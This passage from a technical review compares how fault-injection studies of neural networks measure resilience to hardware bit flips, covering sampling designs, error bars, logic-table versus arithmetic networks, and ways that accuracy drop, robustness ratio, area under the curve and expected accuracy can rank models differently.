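| Separately for each layer | 307,650 | 0.19 | 838,988 | 0.01 |
| Separately for each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 0.06 | 14,894,400 | 0.001 |
| The same, with fewer injections in bits likely to be harmless | 207,837 | 0.08 | 778,951 | 0.008 |

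The whole-network sample missed the 1-point target for individual layers because it spreads injections in proportion to layer size. ResNet-20's first layer has only 432 weights, so it receives 27 of the 16,625 injections. With 27 injections, the estimated failure rate can change only in steps of 3.7 percentage points. Even if all 27 faults were harmless, the layer's true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Meeting the 1-point target for this layer alone requires 10,389 injections.

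Conclusions about bit positions are even less reliable. Each weight has 32 bits, so 27 faults in the first layer leave at least five positions untested. A researcher could easily miss the top exponent bit and conclude that the layer is safe.

*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) describes an earlier comparison of injection methods on U-Net, a widely used design for labelling pixels. A properly designed sample found the network's sensitive parameters, which purely random injections and badly designed samples both failed to reveal.

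The method in the last row of the table needs the fewest injections to study individual bits. Before injecting any faults, the team calculated how much a flip in each bit position would change the weights on average. They assumed that small changes rarely cause failures and set p close to zero for those bits, which shrinks the sample. The check against every possible fault supports that assumption for these two networks. A researcher using another number format would need to test it again.

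### When a 1-point margin is too wide

The full campaigns also gave the true failure rates: 1.16% for ResNet-20 and 1.11% for MobileNetV2. With a margin of 1 point, an estimate of 1.16% allows anything from 0.16% to 2.16%, which is too wide to show that one network fails twice as often as another. A margin of 0.1 points would be far more useful, but with p set to 0.5 it requires 1.5 million injections in ResNet-20.

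*An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of injections by sampling in stages. The method starts with a small sample and uses its failure rate to calculate how many more injections are needed. In one example, 670 faults gave a failure rate of 1.32% with a margin of error of 1.14 percentage points. Another 206 brought the margin down to 0.98 points, and the campaign stopped at 876 injections instead of 16,625. For a margin of 0.1 points, ResNet-20 needed about 70,000 injections on average.

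This method does need fewer injections, but its margin is less dependable when failures are rare. The 876 injections included only about 11 failures. An exact calculation from 11 failures gives a range of roughly 0.5% to 2.6%, which extends further above the estimate than the stated margin. The formula also assumes a number of injections fixed in advance, but this method decides when to stop based on the results. If a sample happens to contain few failures, the margin is narrow and sampling stops early, so the estimates will tend to be slightly low.

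If the opening sample contains no failures, the calculated margin is zero and the campaign ends. When the target is 0.1 points, the opening sample has about 1,850 faults. If none of them causes a failure, the researcher can be 99% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.25%.

A failure rate for the whole network also combines bits with very different failure rates. In ResNet-20, the overall rate was 1.16%, but the rate for the top exponent bit was close to 50%, and no fault in the lowest 20 bit positions caused a failure.

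### Sampling by value

*TreeFI* goes further and samples according to the number being corrupted, because the same flip can be harmless in one number and disastrous in another. For each layer and bit position, the method divides the fault-free values into ranges in which a flip has a similar effect. It injects more faults into ranges that are common or whose effect is hard to predict. The estimated failure rate is then

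Σ W(k) × f(k),

where W(k) is the share of values in range k and f(k) is the failure rate measured there. Tyagi and colleagues also use a weighted sum in *Thales*, but their weights reflect where hardware faults strike, so they change the quantity being estimated. The weights in *TreeFI* only correct for uneven sampling.

The test on ResNet8, a small image classifier, compared three methods with the results of all 9.4 million possible activation faults. Each method aimed for a 1-point margin at 99% confidence:

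| Method | Injections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| By bit position (2023) | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
| In stages (2025) | 979,021 | 9 h 35 min |
| By value (*TreeFI*, 2026) | 34,934 | 28 min |

The average errors of all three stayed within the target, and *TreeFI* had the smallest in the most fragile layers. For faults in weights, which vary less than activations, the reduction relative to the 2023 method was smaller, about 9.5 times on the same network. Of 88 combinations of settings tried, 60 kept every layer and bit position within the target, and the rest failed because they concentrated the injections too heavily.

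None of these margins covers the gap between simulated and real faults.

### Fault patterns, test items and training seeds

Results under faults vary mainly with the fault pattern, the test items and the training seed. The fault pattern determines which bits go wrong. The test items are a sample of the images or questions the network might be given. The training seed sets the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so two networks with the same design can end up with different weights.

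Most error bars cover only the fault pattern:

| Study | What the error bar shows | Repeats | What changed between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | One standard deviation | 50 | Fault pattern |
| Reagen and colleagues, single layers | One standard deviation | 150 | Fault pattern |
| Vinck and colleagues | 95% confidence interval | 3 | Fault pattern |
| Dangarikar and Merkel | One standard deviation | 5 | Fault pattern and training seed |

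Error bars that show a standard deviation can't be compared directly with bars that show a confidence interval. A standard deviation measures how much single runs differ, and adding runs does not shrink it. A confidence interval shows how precisely the mean has been estimated. A 95% interval extends about 0.28 standard deviations either side of the mean with 50 fault patterns, but should extend about 2.5 with only three.

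Dangarikar and Merkel attribute the large spread between their runs to the particular pattern of faulty weights. Their explanation may be right, but each run also started from different random weights, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. Testing each trained network with many fault patterns would have separated them.

Stutz and colleagues avoid one source of noise by using the same 50 bit-error patterns for every network they compare. An unusually harmful pattern then affects all the networks, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between their results. This works best when the networks have the same layout, because each pattern then hits corresponding bits in every network.

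Testing more fault patterns does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of test items. Stutz and colleagues calculated a guaranteed limit, at 99% confidence, on how far a test could understate a network's true error. Even with a million fault patterns, the limit is 4.1 percentage points for 10,000 test images and 1.7 points for 100,000. The limit is very cautious because it holds for any network. For a network with a 7.4% error, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 0.7 points on 10,000 images, which is still larger than some of the differences between networks in their results.

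The training seed matters when a researcher wants to draw a conclusion about a design and not just one trained copy. The 20 copies that Pyne and colleagues trained, whose tolerable flip rates differed by up to four times, suggest that it can matter a lot. Suppose that accuracy under faults has a standard deviation of 5 points between trained copies and 6 points between fault patterns. The figures are invented. Testing one copy with 50 patterns gives a standard error for the design of

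√(5² + 6² / 50) ≈ 5.1 points.

Testing five copies with ten different patterns each takes the same 50 runs and gives

√(5² / 5 + 6² / 50) ≈ 2.4 points.

The error bar on the single copy would include only the variation due to fault patterns, which is 6 / √50, or 0.85 points. A reader who took it as the uncertainty for the design would underestimate that uncertainty by a factor of six.

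## Comparing networks that store information differently: logic networks, 2026

The same flip rate can easily mean something different for networks that store information in different ways, which makes comparing them unfair. Extra runs reduce random error but don't fix this problem. Two studies from 2026 compared ordinary networks, which multiply inputs by weights and add up the results, with logic networks, which do no multiplication.

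A logic network consists of small lookup tables. Each table reads a few bits, treats them as an address, and outputs the bit stored at that address. A table with three inputs has eight entries, for the addresses 000 to 111. In the last layer, each class has its own group of tables, and the network picks the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, a team based mainly at the University of Texas at Austin flipped stored bits in both kinds of network. The tasks came from MLPerf Tiny, a set of benchmarks for very small devices, and included recognising handwritten digits, clothing and spoken keywords. The team tested about 100 random fault patterns at each flip rate.

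### How far one flip can spread

The team first worked out the expected squared error in a neuron's weighted sum, without using any dataset. If the weights are B-bit whole numbers, flipping bit k changes a weight by 2^k. Adding up the squares for all the bits gives, at low flip rates,

expected squared error ≈ p × (4^B − 1) / 3 × Σ x²,

where p is the flip rate and the x's are the neuron's inputs. The middle factor is 21,845 for 8 bits and 85 for 4 bits. In a binary network, where every weight is −1 or 1, a flip always changes the weight by 2, so the factor is 4. Floating point is far worse because of its exponent bits.

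The formula exaggerates the benefit of fewer bits because it treats one integer step as the same change in weight in every format. An 8-bit network usually divides much the same range of weights into finer steps than a 4-bit one, and Huang, Xue and colleagues had shown that the range matters far more than the number of bits. The integer networks in the experiments scaled their weights this way, so the 4^B factor can't explain any advantage the smaller formats had there.

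Binary networks probably benefit for a different reason. All their weights are at the ends of the range, while most 8-bit weights are near zero, so an error of a given size is smaller relative to the binary network's normal signal.

The activation function also affects how errors spread. ReLU passes on a positive error of any size. A step function outputs only 0 or 1, so an error has no effect unless it pushes the sum across the threshold. Sparse inputs also help because a damaged weight has no effect when its input is zero.

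For depth, the team used a simple model in which each layer multiplies the incoming squared error by λ² and adds its own error ν. After L layers, the total is

ν × (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2(L − 1))).

If λ² is 2, six layers produce 63 times the error of one layer. If λ² is 0.5, the total error stays below twice that of one layer, however deep the network is.

Lookup tables combine most of these advantages. Flipping one entry in a six-input table changes the output for only one of its 64 addresses, and the damage per flip provably halves with each extra input. But each extra input doubles the number of entries that can flip. If each entry flips with probability p, the chance of reading a wrong entry is therefore p whatever the size of the table.

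### From one flip in 100,000 to one in five

In the experiments, the accuracy of floating-point networks collapsed when about 1 in 100,000 bits were flipped, while binary networks kept usable accuracy up to about 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point networks had lost about 62 percentage points of accuracy on average, and the lookup-table networks had lost almost none. The lookup-table networks lost about 2 points with one bit in ten flipped and about 8 with one in five flipped. Their accuracy fell to chance level only when half the bits were flipped.

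An earlier study by some of the same researchers helps to explain this. In *Dendrite-inspired Computing to Improve Resilience of Neural Networks to Faults*, John, França and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler kind of lookup-table network, in which the tables vote directly for each class. They point out that only the order of the vote totals matters, and that this order usually stays the same as long as fewer than half the bits are wrong.

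A larger network can be safer at the same flip rate even though it contains more wrong bits. In a hypothetical example, 60% of the tables for the right class vote for it, 50% of the tables for its closest rival vote for the rival, and one stored bit in five is wrong. Each wrong bit reverses a vote, so the right class's expected lead shrinks from 10% of the tables to 6%. With 100 tables per class, the expected lead is 6 votes with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the rival wins about 14% of the time. With 1,000 tables per class, the expected lead is 60 votes with a standard deviation of 18, so the rival wins about once in 2,500 times. John and colleagues found this pattern in networks of 70, 210 and 960 kilobytes, where the larger ones lost less accuracy at high fault rates.

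In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. At a flip rate of 1 in 100,000, a digit-recognition network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40 points of accuracy, while one with 64 lost little. The team attributes this to a systematic error that grows with the square of the number of inputs, but at such a low flip rate that error should make up no more than a few per cent of the total squared error. A simpler explanation is that the wider network has 16 times as many weights, so it received about 260 flips, compared with 16 in the narrower one.

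### Accuracy that comes back

Lookup-table networks with two, four or six layers regained much of their accuracy as the flip rate approached 1, the point at which every stored bit is wrong. Those with an odd number of layers tended to produce inverted outputs.

At a flip rate of 1, the first layer reads the correct input but outputs the opposite of every correct bit. The second layer therefore looks up the opposite address in a table whose contents are also reversed. If the original table held opposite bits at opposite addresses, the two reversals cancel and the output is correct. A table that copies one of its inputs has this property at every address. A table that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 has it at 00 and 11, but not at 01 and 10.

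Trained tables seem to have the property often enough to make the recovery visible. The team expects the recovery to weaken in deeper networks, where cancellation has to succeed more times. With an odd number of layers, nothing cancels the last reversal, so the class that should get the most votes tends to get the fewest, and accuracy can fall below chance.

No engineer would choose a memory in which every bit is wrong, but these curves expose a problem with bit-flip tolerance. Suppose that a two-layer network has these accuracies, which are invented:

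| Flip rate | Accuracy | Keeps 95% of fault-free accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 88% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 82% | No |
| 0.5 | 10% | No |
| 1 | 87% | Yes |

The highest flip rate at which the network passes is 1, although it is useless at 0.5. As with the network that Stutz and colleagues trained on a fixed fault pattern, the remedy is to require a pass at every lower flip rate too. This first-crossing rule puts the tolerance between 0.1 and 0.2. Measuring the area under the curve doesn't solve the problem, because the area includes accuracy recovered at flip rates where nobody would use the network.

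The first-crossing rule is more sensitive to noise, since a single average that crosses the threshold by chance can end the passing range too early. An experimenter who finds a crossing should retest that flip rate with more fault patterns before accepting the result.

### 140 flips against 11

The second study, *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors with Logic Neural Networks* (Bileska, Gerlach and colleagues, 2026), compares two networks with nearly the same fault-free accuracy. It concerns chips for future particle colliders, whose detectors will produce too much data to send elsewhere for processing. Both networks sort particle tracks into three classes by momentum and charge. One is a logic network made of two-input tables, and the other is an ordinary network with compact integer weights.

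The team flipped bits only in the input, not in the weights or tables. They then repeated the test with networks that they had trained on corrupted inputs:

| | Logic network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits | 1,400 | 112 |
| Flips at a rate of 10% | 140 | about 11 |
| Accuracy without faults | 80.7% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy at about 10% | 47% | 36% |
| Accuracy at about 10%, after training with faults | 72% | 46% |

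These are balanced accuracies, which weight each class equally, so guessing would score 33.3%. Without fault training, the ordinary network scores close to that. Its chance-corrected ratio is 0.06, compared with 0.29 for the logic network.

The two networks have similar fault-free accuracies, which makes these results much easier to interpret. The logic network does better whether robustness is measured by the accuracy drop, the plain ratio or the corrected ratio. However, the faults were not matched, since the logic network received more than 12 times as many flips and each one probably mattered less.

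Both networks receive the same 14 measurements. The ordinary network reads each one as an 8-bit number. The logic network compares each one with 100 increasing thresholds and records a 1 for every threshold the measurement exceeds and a 0 for the rest, so a measurement that exceeds 60 thresholds becomes 60 ones followed by 40 zeros. Flipping one bit changes the number of ones to 59 or 61, and the surrounding bits still show roughly where the ones should end.

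Engineers have long used redundant codes like this to tolerate errors. *Survey of Stochastic Computing* (Alaghi and Hayes, 2013) describes a method that represents a number by the share of 1s in a string of bits. A string of eight bits with three 1s represents 3/8, and flipping any one bit changes the value to 2/8 or 4/8. In ordinary binary, 3/8 is 0.011, and flipping the first bit after the point gives 0.111, or 7/8. But the redundant code needs far more bits. Increasing the precision from 4 to 8 binary digits lengthens the string from 16 bits to 256.

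The same arithmetic applies to the particle classifiers. On average, a random flip moves an 8-bit number by an eighth of its range, and a flip in the 100-bit code moves the count of ones by a hundredth of its range. At a flip rate of 10%, each 8-bit number receives an average of 0.8 flips and each 100-bit code receives 10, so the total movement is a tenth of the range in both codes.

The random error has a standard deviation of only 3% of the range in the count of ones, because ten small changes partly cancel. It is about 17% in the 8-bit code, where nothing offsets a single large change. Faults also shift values towards the middle of the range, by the same proportion in both codes. Training with faults can teach a network to correct for this predictable shift, but not for the random error. This may be why the training helped the logic network more, although its gates read individual bits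 and do not simply count them.

The experiment shows that the logic network and its input code together tolerate more corruption than the ordinary network with its own code, but not how much of the advantage comes from the logic. Bileska and colleagues could separate the effect of the logic from that of the code by giving the ordinary network the same 1,400 bits. They could also corrupt the measurements before encoding them, so that both networks would receive equally wrong values and the code's redundancy wouldn't help.

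### The same total error in different sizes

A flip rate shows how often errors happen but not how large they are. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, tested the two separately in OPT-1.3B, a small language model. They added errors of equal size to the results of its matrix multiplications, keeping the total fixed:

total error = number of errors × size of each error.

For example, a total error of about 33.6 million could be one error of that size or 8,192 errors of 4,096 each. The team then measured how well the model predicted the last word of a passage.

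Some parts of the model tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but failed with a moderate number of medium-sized errors. One such part calculates the keys, which help the model decide which earlier words matter. A few large errors spoil only a few values, and very small errors hardly matter however many there are. Medium-sized errors can be both numerous enough and large enough to cause harm.

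Other parts tolerated many small errors but not large ones. These parts come just before a normalisation step, which divides a list of numbers by their standard deviation. In one example, a single large error raised the standard deviation from 2.83 to 6.30, so the step shrank all the correct values to less than half their usual size.

The same flip rate produces a different mix of error sizes in each type of network, which matters when comparing them. In floating-point networks, most flips change a value slightly and a few change it enormously, while in logic networks every wrong table entry changes one output bit. Weighting flips by their size would still not fully describe the stress on a network, since Xie and colleagues found very different accuracies at the same total error.

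An average flip rate also doesn't show which bits flip. *Generalized Water-filling for Source-aware Energy-efficient SRAMs* (2017) proposes weighting each bit's error probability by the square of its value, so that each bit counts four times as much as the one below it. Suppose every bit of an 8-bit number has a 1% chance of flipping. If the designer fully protects the top bit and the other seven flip slightly more often, keeping the average at 1%, the expected squared error falls by a factor of 3.5.

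### What to hold fixed

As with the Ares networks, the result depends heavily on whether the comparison uses flip rates or flip counts. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, the digit reader takes up 795 kilobytes in its 32-bit floating-point version and 6 kilobytes in its lookup-table version. The floating-point networks collapse when around 1 in 100,000 bits is flipped, which is about 65 flips in the digit reader. The lookup-table networks lose about 2 points when 1 in 10 bits is flipped, or about 4,900 flips in the digit reader. The lookup-table networks therefore tolerate a flip rate 10,000 times higher, but in the digit reader this is about 75 times as many flips.

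An experimenter cannot always flip the same number of bits in each network. The ordinary particle classifier has only 112 input bits, so flipping 140 is impossible. The experimenter could flip 11 in each network, but that would corrupt only 0.8% of the logic network's input.

When two networks use the same amount of memory, the same bit-flip rate means the same number of flipped bits. *From Arithmetic to Logic* used equal memory to test sparsity, and networks with at least 90% of their weights removed still lasted longer than dense ones. This is stronger evidence than the test of wide and narrow networks. Equal memory could also favour a compact design, since 795 kilobytes would hold more than 130 copies of the lookup-table digit reader, and the copies could vote on each answer.

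Circuits can fail as well as memory. The logic network for particle tracks needs about 14,000 basic circuit elements, compared with 276,000 for the ordinary network, so it would have fewer places for radiation to damage. These totals leave out the circuits that encode the input, and the experiment didn't inject faults into any circuits.

Networks for battery-powered devices may be best compared at equal energy. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* reports energy savings of about 20% with 8-bit weights, with an accuracy loss of less than 0.8 percentage points, and about 30% with 4-bit weights, with a loss of less than 2 points. These savings come from lowering the voltage and don't include the benefit of storing fewer bits. If energy is proportional to the number of bits read, the 4-bit network uses half as much energy as the 8-bit one before the voltage is lowered. Afterward, the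 4-bit network uses 35% of the 8-bit network's original energy, while the 8-bit network uses 80%.

The networks also need to be accurate enough for the job before any faults occur. On the keyword task, the floating-point network started slightly ahead of the binary one, but its accuracy collapsed at a much lower flip rate. A designer could enlarge the binary network until the two were equally accurate, then test both in the memory the device will use. The larger binary network would receive more flips, and the comparison should include them because the network needs the extra size to match the other's accuracy.

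## When the three measures rank models differently

If a designer enlarges one network until it matches another's fault-free accuracy, the accuracy drop and the robustness ratio always rank the two in the same order. When the starting accuracies differ, the measures can disagree. They can also agree and both point to the model that makes more mistakes. This invented pair of models shows how:

| Flip rate | Model A | Model B |
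|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 78% |
| 10 in a million | 60% | 74% |

### When drop and ratio must agree

The accuracy drop equals A0 × (1 − robustness ratio), so if two models have the same A0, the one with the higher ratio has the smaller drop.

If they have different A0s and the more accurate model loses fewer points, it also loses a smaller share, so the measures still agree. They can disagree only when the more accurate model loses more points, and then only if

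1 < (its drop / the other's drop) < (its A0 / the other's A0).

For A and B, the upper limit is 95 / 80, or 1.19. When B loses 2 points, the measures disagree only if A loses between 2 and 2.4 points. At a flip rate of 1 in a million, A loses 5 points, so B does better on both measures, with a ratio of 0.975 against A's 0.947.

Accuracy drop and robustness ratio can rank BoolQ and HumanEval in opposite orders because the fault-free accuracies on the two benchmarks differ by a factor of nearly two. The two particle classifiers that Bileska and colleagues compared have fault-free accuracies less than one percentage point apart, so the two measures can rank them differently only if the larger accuracy drop is less than 1.01 times the smaller.

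### A smaller drop and more mistakes

B has the smaller drop and the higher ratio at 1 in a million, but it is 78% accurate and A is 90% accurate, so B would give 12 more wrong answers in every hundred.

The same thing happens with real networks. Stutz and colleagues trained 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks with their weights confined to ranges of different widths. These are the average shares of images misclassified:

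| Range of weights | No flips | 0.1% of bits flipped | 1% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 4.32% | 5.54% | 32.05% |
| −0.15 to 0.15 | 4.42% | 5.31% | 13.08% |
| −0.05 to 0.05 | 5.44% | 5.90% | 7.18% |
| −0.025 to 0.025 | 7.10% | 7.40% | 8.18% |

The network with the narrowest range has the smallest drop at both flip rates, 0.30 and 1.08 points. The network with the next-narrowest range loses 0.46 and 1.74 points but makes fewer mistakes in every column. A reader who saw only the drops or ratios would therefore choose the less accurate network.

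Relative measures can still be useful. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), which tests models on degraded images, uses the relative drop to separate the damage from the model's base performance, and calls this fairer. That suits a researcher studying why one design is more fragile than another, but an engineer choosing a model also needs the base performance.

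The choice of measure can change a general conclusion about a field. According to *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness to degraded images was largely unrelated to accuracy when they used a measure proportional to the accuracy drop. By their unadjusted measure, more accurate classifiers also did better on the degraded images. *VanillaBench* (2026), which covers images altered to fool a classifier, reports ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack as separate scores.

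### Relative and absolute thresholds

To measure bit-flip tolerance, the experimenter can require each model to keep a set share of its own accuracy, as in R(x), or require the same minimum accuracy from every model.

Suppose each model must keep 95% of its fault-free accuracy. For B, that means at least 76%, which is halfway between its 78% accuracy at a flip rate of 1 in a million and its 74% at 10 in a million. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of flip rates gives B a tolerance of √10, or about 3.2, in a million. A must keep at least 90.25%, but its accuracy is already down to 90% at 1 in a million, so its tolerance is just under 1 in a million.

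Now suppose that both models must be at least 80% accurate. A's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% between the two flip rates and reaches 80% a third of the way down, at a flip rate of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, in a million. B starts at exactly 80%, so it tolerates no loss. A therefore ranks higher under this absolute threshold, although B ranks higher under the relative one.

Bit-flip tolerance also depends on the interpolation method. Interpolating on a linear scale would raise B's tolerance in the first test from 3.2 to 5.5 in a million, and A's in the second from 2.2 to 4 in a million.

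A relative threshold can rank two models differently from the robustness ratio only if the models' ratios change order as the flip rate rises. B keeps a larger share of its accuracy than A at both flip rates tested, so its R(x) is higher for any x within the tested range.

Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, report a case where the two kinds of threshold disagree. Their networks predict numbers instead of classes, so Ma and Bloom measure the typical size of the error and define tolerance as the share of corrupted weight bits at which this error has risen by 5%. In one test, the networks predict when boiling water will stop cooling a hot tube effectively. The unprotected network tolerated corruption in 0.063% of its weight bits, and a network that repairs its own weights tolerated 0.218%, over three times as much.

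But training the network for self-repair had raised its fault-free error by about 12%. When Ma and Bloom measured the 5% rise from the lowest fault-free error of any model, all eight trained copies of the self-repairing network had a tolerance of zero. The researchers therefore did not convert the 0.218% into an operating lifetime. On their other five datasets, self-repair changed the fault-free error by only a few per cent.

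### Crossing curves

The accuracy curves of models A and B cross at a flip rate of about 2.9 in a million, where both are about 76% accurate. A is more accurate below that rate and B above it. Under an absolute threshold, A therefore has the higher bit-flip tolerance if the required accuracy is above 76%, and B does if it is lower. At 75%, for example, A tolerates a flip rate of 3.2 in a million and B tolerates 5.6.

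In the experiment by Stutz and colleagues, a different network has the lowest error in each column of the table. They therefore plot the lowest error any of their networks achieves at each flip rate. An engineer who knows the memory's flip rate can pick the best network for that rate without having to decide which is best overall.

Curves are likely to cross whenever protection against faults lowers fault-free accuracy. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained language models on simulated hardware that randomly drops small blocks of weights from calculations. These models lost little performance until the fault rate exceeded the training rate, while conventionally trained models deteriorated as soon as faults appeared. But the protected models needed more training data to reach the same performance.

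McCourt and colleagues replace the drop and the ratio with an estimate of how large a conventional model on perfect hardware would have to be to predict text as well as the model with faults. If a model with a billion weights performs under faults like a fault-free model with 400 million, its useful capacity is 40%. Every model is compared with the same fault-free family, so a poor starting score cannot make a model look robust. Useful capacity, as a percentage, first fell as the models grew and then recovered. The disadvantage is that the method requires training many fault-free models of different sizes.

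### What the area under the curve hides

Hoang and colleagues calculate the area under the accuracy curve with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring test results with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them. The area gives credit for high fault-free accuracy as well as for a slow decline. But models A and B can change places depending on the range of flip rates and the scale of the axis:

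| Flip rates (per million) | Scale | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Linear | 0.925 | 0.790 |
| 0 to 10 | Linear | 0.768 | 0.763 |
| 0.1 to 10 | Logarithmic | 0.836 | 0.775 |
| 1 to 10 | Logarithmic | 0.750 | 0.760 |

(The third row uses interpolated accuracies of 94.5% and 79.8% at 0.1 in a million.)

On a linear scale from 0 to 10 in a million, nine-tenths of the area comes from flip rates above 1 in a million. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the flip rate counts equally. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the experimenter must choose a starting point. Starting lower adds more of the region where faults hardly matter, which helps whichever model has the higher fault-free accuracy.

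Even the second row is uncertain, because there are no results for rates between 1 and 10 in a million. If accuracy falls linearly between those rates on a logarithmic scale, the areas become 0.72 for A and 0.76 for B, which puts B clearly ahead.

Ma and Bloom found a reversal of this kind in their own results. They measured the area of the extra error caused by faults, on a logarithmic scale, and divided it by the area for an unprotected network, so lower is better. They compared their self-repairing network with a standard error-correcting code that can repair one wrong bit per block:

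| Share of bits corrupted | Error-correcting code | Self-repairing network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 0.01% to 100% | 0.99 | 0.72 |

These are medians over six datasets. The code does better at low fault levels, where most errors are single flips, but bursts of flips overwhelm it at higher levels. The wider range includes unacceptable fault levels, since nearly all the networks perform no better than untrained ones once 30% to 40% of the bits are wrong. The narrower range is probably more useful for a device that reloads its weights often.

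Dividing by the unprotected network's area can also exaggerate small differences when that area is small. On one dataset, faults in the narrower range barely affected the unprotected network, so the self-repairing network's small extra error gave it a score of 2.96. That score raised its average over the six datasets to 1.11, which is worse than no protection, although its median was 0.76.

The area under the accuracy curve can also hide rare failures. Hoang and colleagues capped the activations of an AlexNet CIFAR-10 classifier with 72.8% fault-free accuracy and reported a 173% larger area for flip rates from 0 to 10 in a million. At only 0.05 in a million, the worst unprotected copy was 13.66% accurate, while the worst protected copy was close to 72.8%. On a linear scale, flip rates up to 0.05 in a million make up 0.5% of the range, so this difference hardly affects the area.

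### How often faults happen

None of these measures includes how often the model runs with a fault present. If that happens for a share q of its answers, then

expected accuracy = (1 − q) × A0 + q × Af = A0 − q × accuracy drop.

For models A and B, with Af measured at a flip rate of 10 in a million, this gives:

| Share of answers affected, q | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.97% | 79.99% |
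| 10% | 91.5% | 79.4% |
| 60% | 74.0% | 76.4% |
| 100% | 60% | 74% |

A is 15 points more accurate without faults and 14 points less accurate with them, so it has the higher expected accuracy as long as q is below 15 / (15 + 14), or 52%. The last row describes worn or undervolted memory, where some bits are always wrong and fault-free accuracy no longer matters. With Af measured at 1 in a million, A is better for any q.

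When faults come from particle strikes, q is usually very small. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested one of Google's AI processors in a proton beam to see how well it would tolerate radiation in low orbit. They estimated about one silent corruption per 3 million answers, assuming one answer a second, and judged this rate likely to be acceptable for running models, though not necessarily for training them.

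At that rate, the choice depends mostly on fault-free accuracy. Suppose a protection method prevents a 35-point drop but lowers fault-free accuracy by 0.1 points. It raises expected accuracy only if faults affect more than one answer in 350. If they affect one in 3 million, the method loses about 8,600 times as much accuracy as it preserves.

The value of q also depends on how long each fault lasts. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) irradiated a board while it classified ten images, none of which showed a bird. In one block of 100 answers, the first 61 were correct and the other 39 were all "bird". The board kept running at its normal speed, and none of its monitors showed a problem. The wrong answers stopped when the board reloaded the accelerator as scheduled, less than a second after they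 began. If the board had reloaded only once an hour and the fault had persisted until then, it could have given around 150,000 wrong answers.

Memon and colleagues recommend counting such a run as one event. To calculate q, an engineer must then multiply the event rate by the average number of answers affected. Expected accuracy is the same whether 39 wrong answers come in a row or months apart, but a system that takes a majority vote over several video frames could correct the mistakes only if they were isolated.

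### When the average is the wrong guide

For safety-critical devices, expected accuracy can be almost perfect even when the hardware fails its safety requirement. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of a small commercial accelerator against the strictest car safety level, and all four failed. That level allows fewer than ten failures per billion hours for the whole chip. The accelerator's share of that limit is about one wrong answer in 10¹⁶ for the smallest version and slightly more for the larger ones. Errors at this rate lower expected accuracy by around 10⁻¹⁴ percentage points, too little to show up in any accuracy test.

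Averages also combine mild faults with severe ones. Suppose models C and D are both 95% accurate without faults. Every fault pattern lowers C to 94%. D stays at 95% under 49 of the 50 patterns and falls to 45% under the last. Both average 94% under faults, so they have the same accuracy drop, the same robustness ratio and the same expected accuracy for any q, even though only D fails badly under one of the patterns.

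On the percentile measure that Qin, Zheng and colleagues recommend, with k set to 1, C scores 94% and D scores 45%. They also found that methods that improve average accuracy can do surprisingly little for the worst cases.

*RAPID-DNN* uses the average drop as its reliability goal when choosing how to divide a network among several chips. Every division starts from the same trained network, so differences in fault-free accuracy should not distort the comparison. But if two divisions behaved like C and D, the method would rate them equally reliable. A designer could avoid this by rejecting any division whose worst 1% of cases fall below a set accuracy, then choosing the remaining division with the highest expected accuracy.
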